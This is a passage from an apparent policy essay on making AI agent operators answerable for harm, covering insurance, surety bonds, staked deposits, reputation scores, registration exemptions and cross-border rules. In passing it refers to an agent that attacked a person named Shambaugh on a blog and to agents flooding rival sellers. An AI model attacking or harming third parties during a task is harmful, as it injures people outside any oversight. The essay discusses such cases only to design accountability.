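Even a long record without accidents gives only a rough upper limit on the risk. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 tasks without a flood, an insurer could conclude that the chance of one was below 0.1% per task. It could not yet tell whether the shop owner's check had reduced the chance to 0.02%, and the developer might replace the model before the insurer found out. A law requiring insurance could also require insurers to share anonymised claims, so that small insurers did not each have to start without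 data.

### Bonds and staked deposits

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for three levels of agent registration. The basic level gives the agent an identifier. The middle level adds the name of the responsible operator and details of the agent's function and permissions, in return for some legal protection. The highest level requires a surety bond, which is a financial company's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the operator fails to meet an obligation. The company then claims the money back from the operator, so the operator still has a strong reason to be careful.

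The size of the bond affects both how careful the operator is and how much victims recover. In the original marketplace example, putting slightly more than $2,000 at risk through a bond could lead the operator to make the check under a negligence rule, but the bond would cover only about two-fifths of the rival's $5,000 loss. A $5,000 bond would cover the whole loss if the rival were the only victim, but if the agent flooded four sellers and they lost equal amounts, each would get $1,250.

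A staked deposit is money the operator hands over in advance and loses if the agent misbehaves. It is easier to collect than a court award, but it ties up cash, and someone has to decide who is at fault. A marketplace could hold deposits and rule on small claims between its members, but it could not do this for an outsider, such as someone the agent had attacked on a blog.

*The Agent Economy* proposes that agents stake their reputation instead. Each agent would create its own identity without a human sponsor and earn a score by completing jobs. The score would fall if the agent defaulted. Software would also hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the agent had delivered the work. These arrangements might protect the agent's customers, but lowering its score does not compensate third parties it has harmed. Because agents create their own identities, one with a low score can also replace its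 identity with a new one.

### Hobbyists, open-source projects and foreign operators

Registration could be cheap, as it is for American drone owners, who pay $5 for three years. Insurance would burden hobbyists much more, since an insurer's fixed costs alone might exceed what they spend on running an agent. Drone rules suggest two ways to limit that burden. Drones under 250 grams need no registration if people fly them only for fun, and hobbyists may fly without Remote ID at approved sites. Similar exemptions could cover agents that cannot spend money, publish or contact strangers, and agents in closed test spaces.

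The exemption should depend on what the agent can do, not on whether its operator earns money from it. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was apparently a hobby project, but it could publish online and write to strangers. It would have been reasonable to require its operator to register, though perhaps not to buy a large insurance policy.

Open-source developers would have trouble registering every copy of their software because they do not know who downloads it, so the duty to register should fall on whoever runs the agent. Developers could help by including a simple way to enrol. Some operators would ignore or remove it, and a registry would then depend on platforms and payment companies to refuse unregistered agents.

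Foreign operators raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Arbel and colleagues imagine an A-corp registered in Delaware that deals with businesses in Singapore, Germany and Brazil in a single day. They suggest that countries recognise one another's registrations if they meet minimum standards. Without such standards, operators could register in the country with the weakest requirements, much as many shipowners register ships in countries they have little connection to.

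Shipping law also offers a partial remedy. Under an international convention on oil pollution, tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly. Countries that have joined the convention must require proof of that insurance from tankers entering their ports, including tankers registered in countries that have not joined. A marketplace could similarly require every agent that trades there to have an insurer that local victims can sue, wherever the operator lives. The rival seller would then not have to pursue the shop owner abroad, but this would not help someone attacked on an independent website, where there is no marketplace to require insurance.
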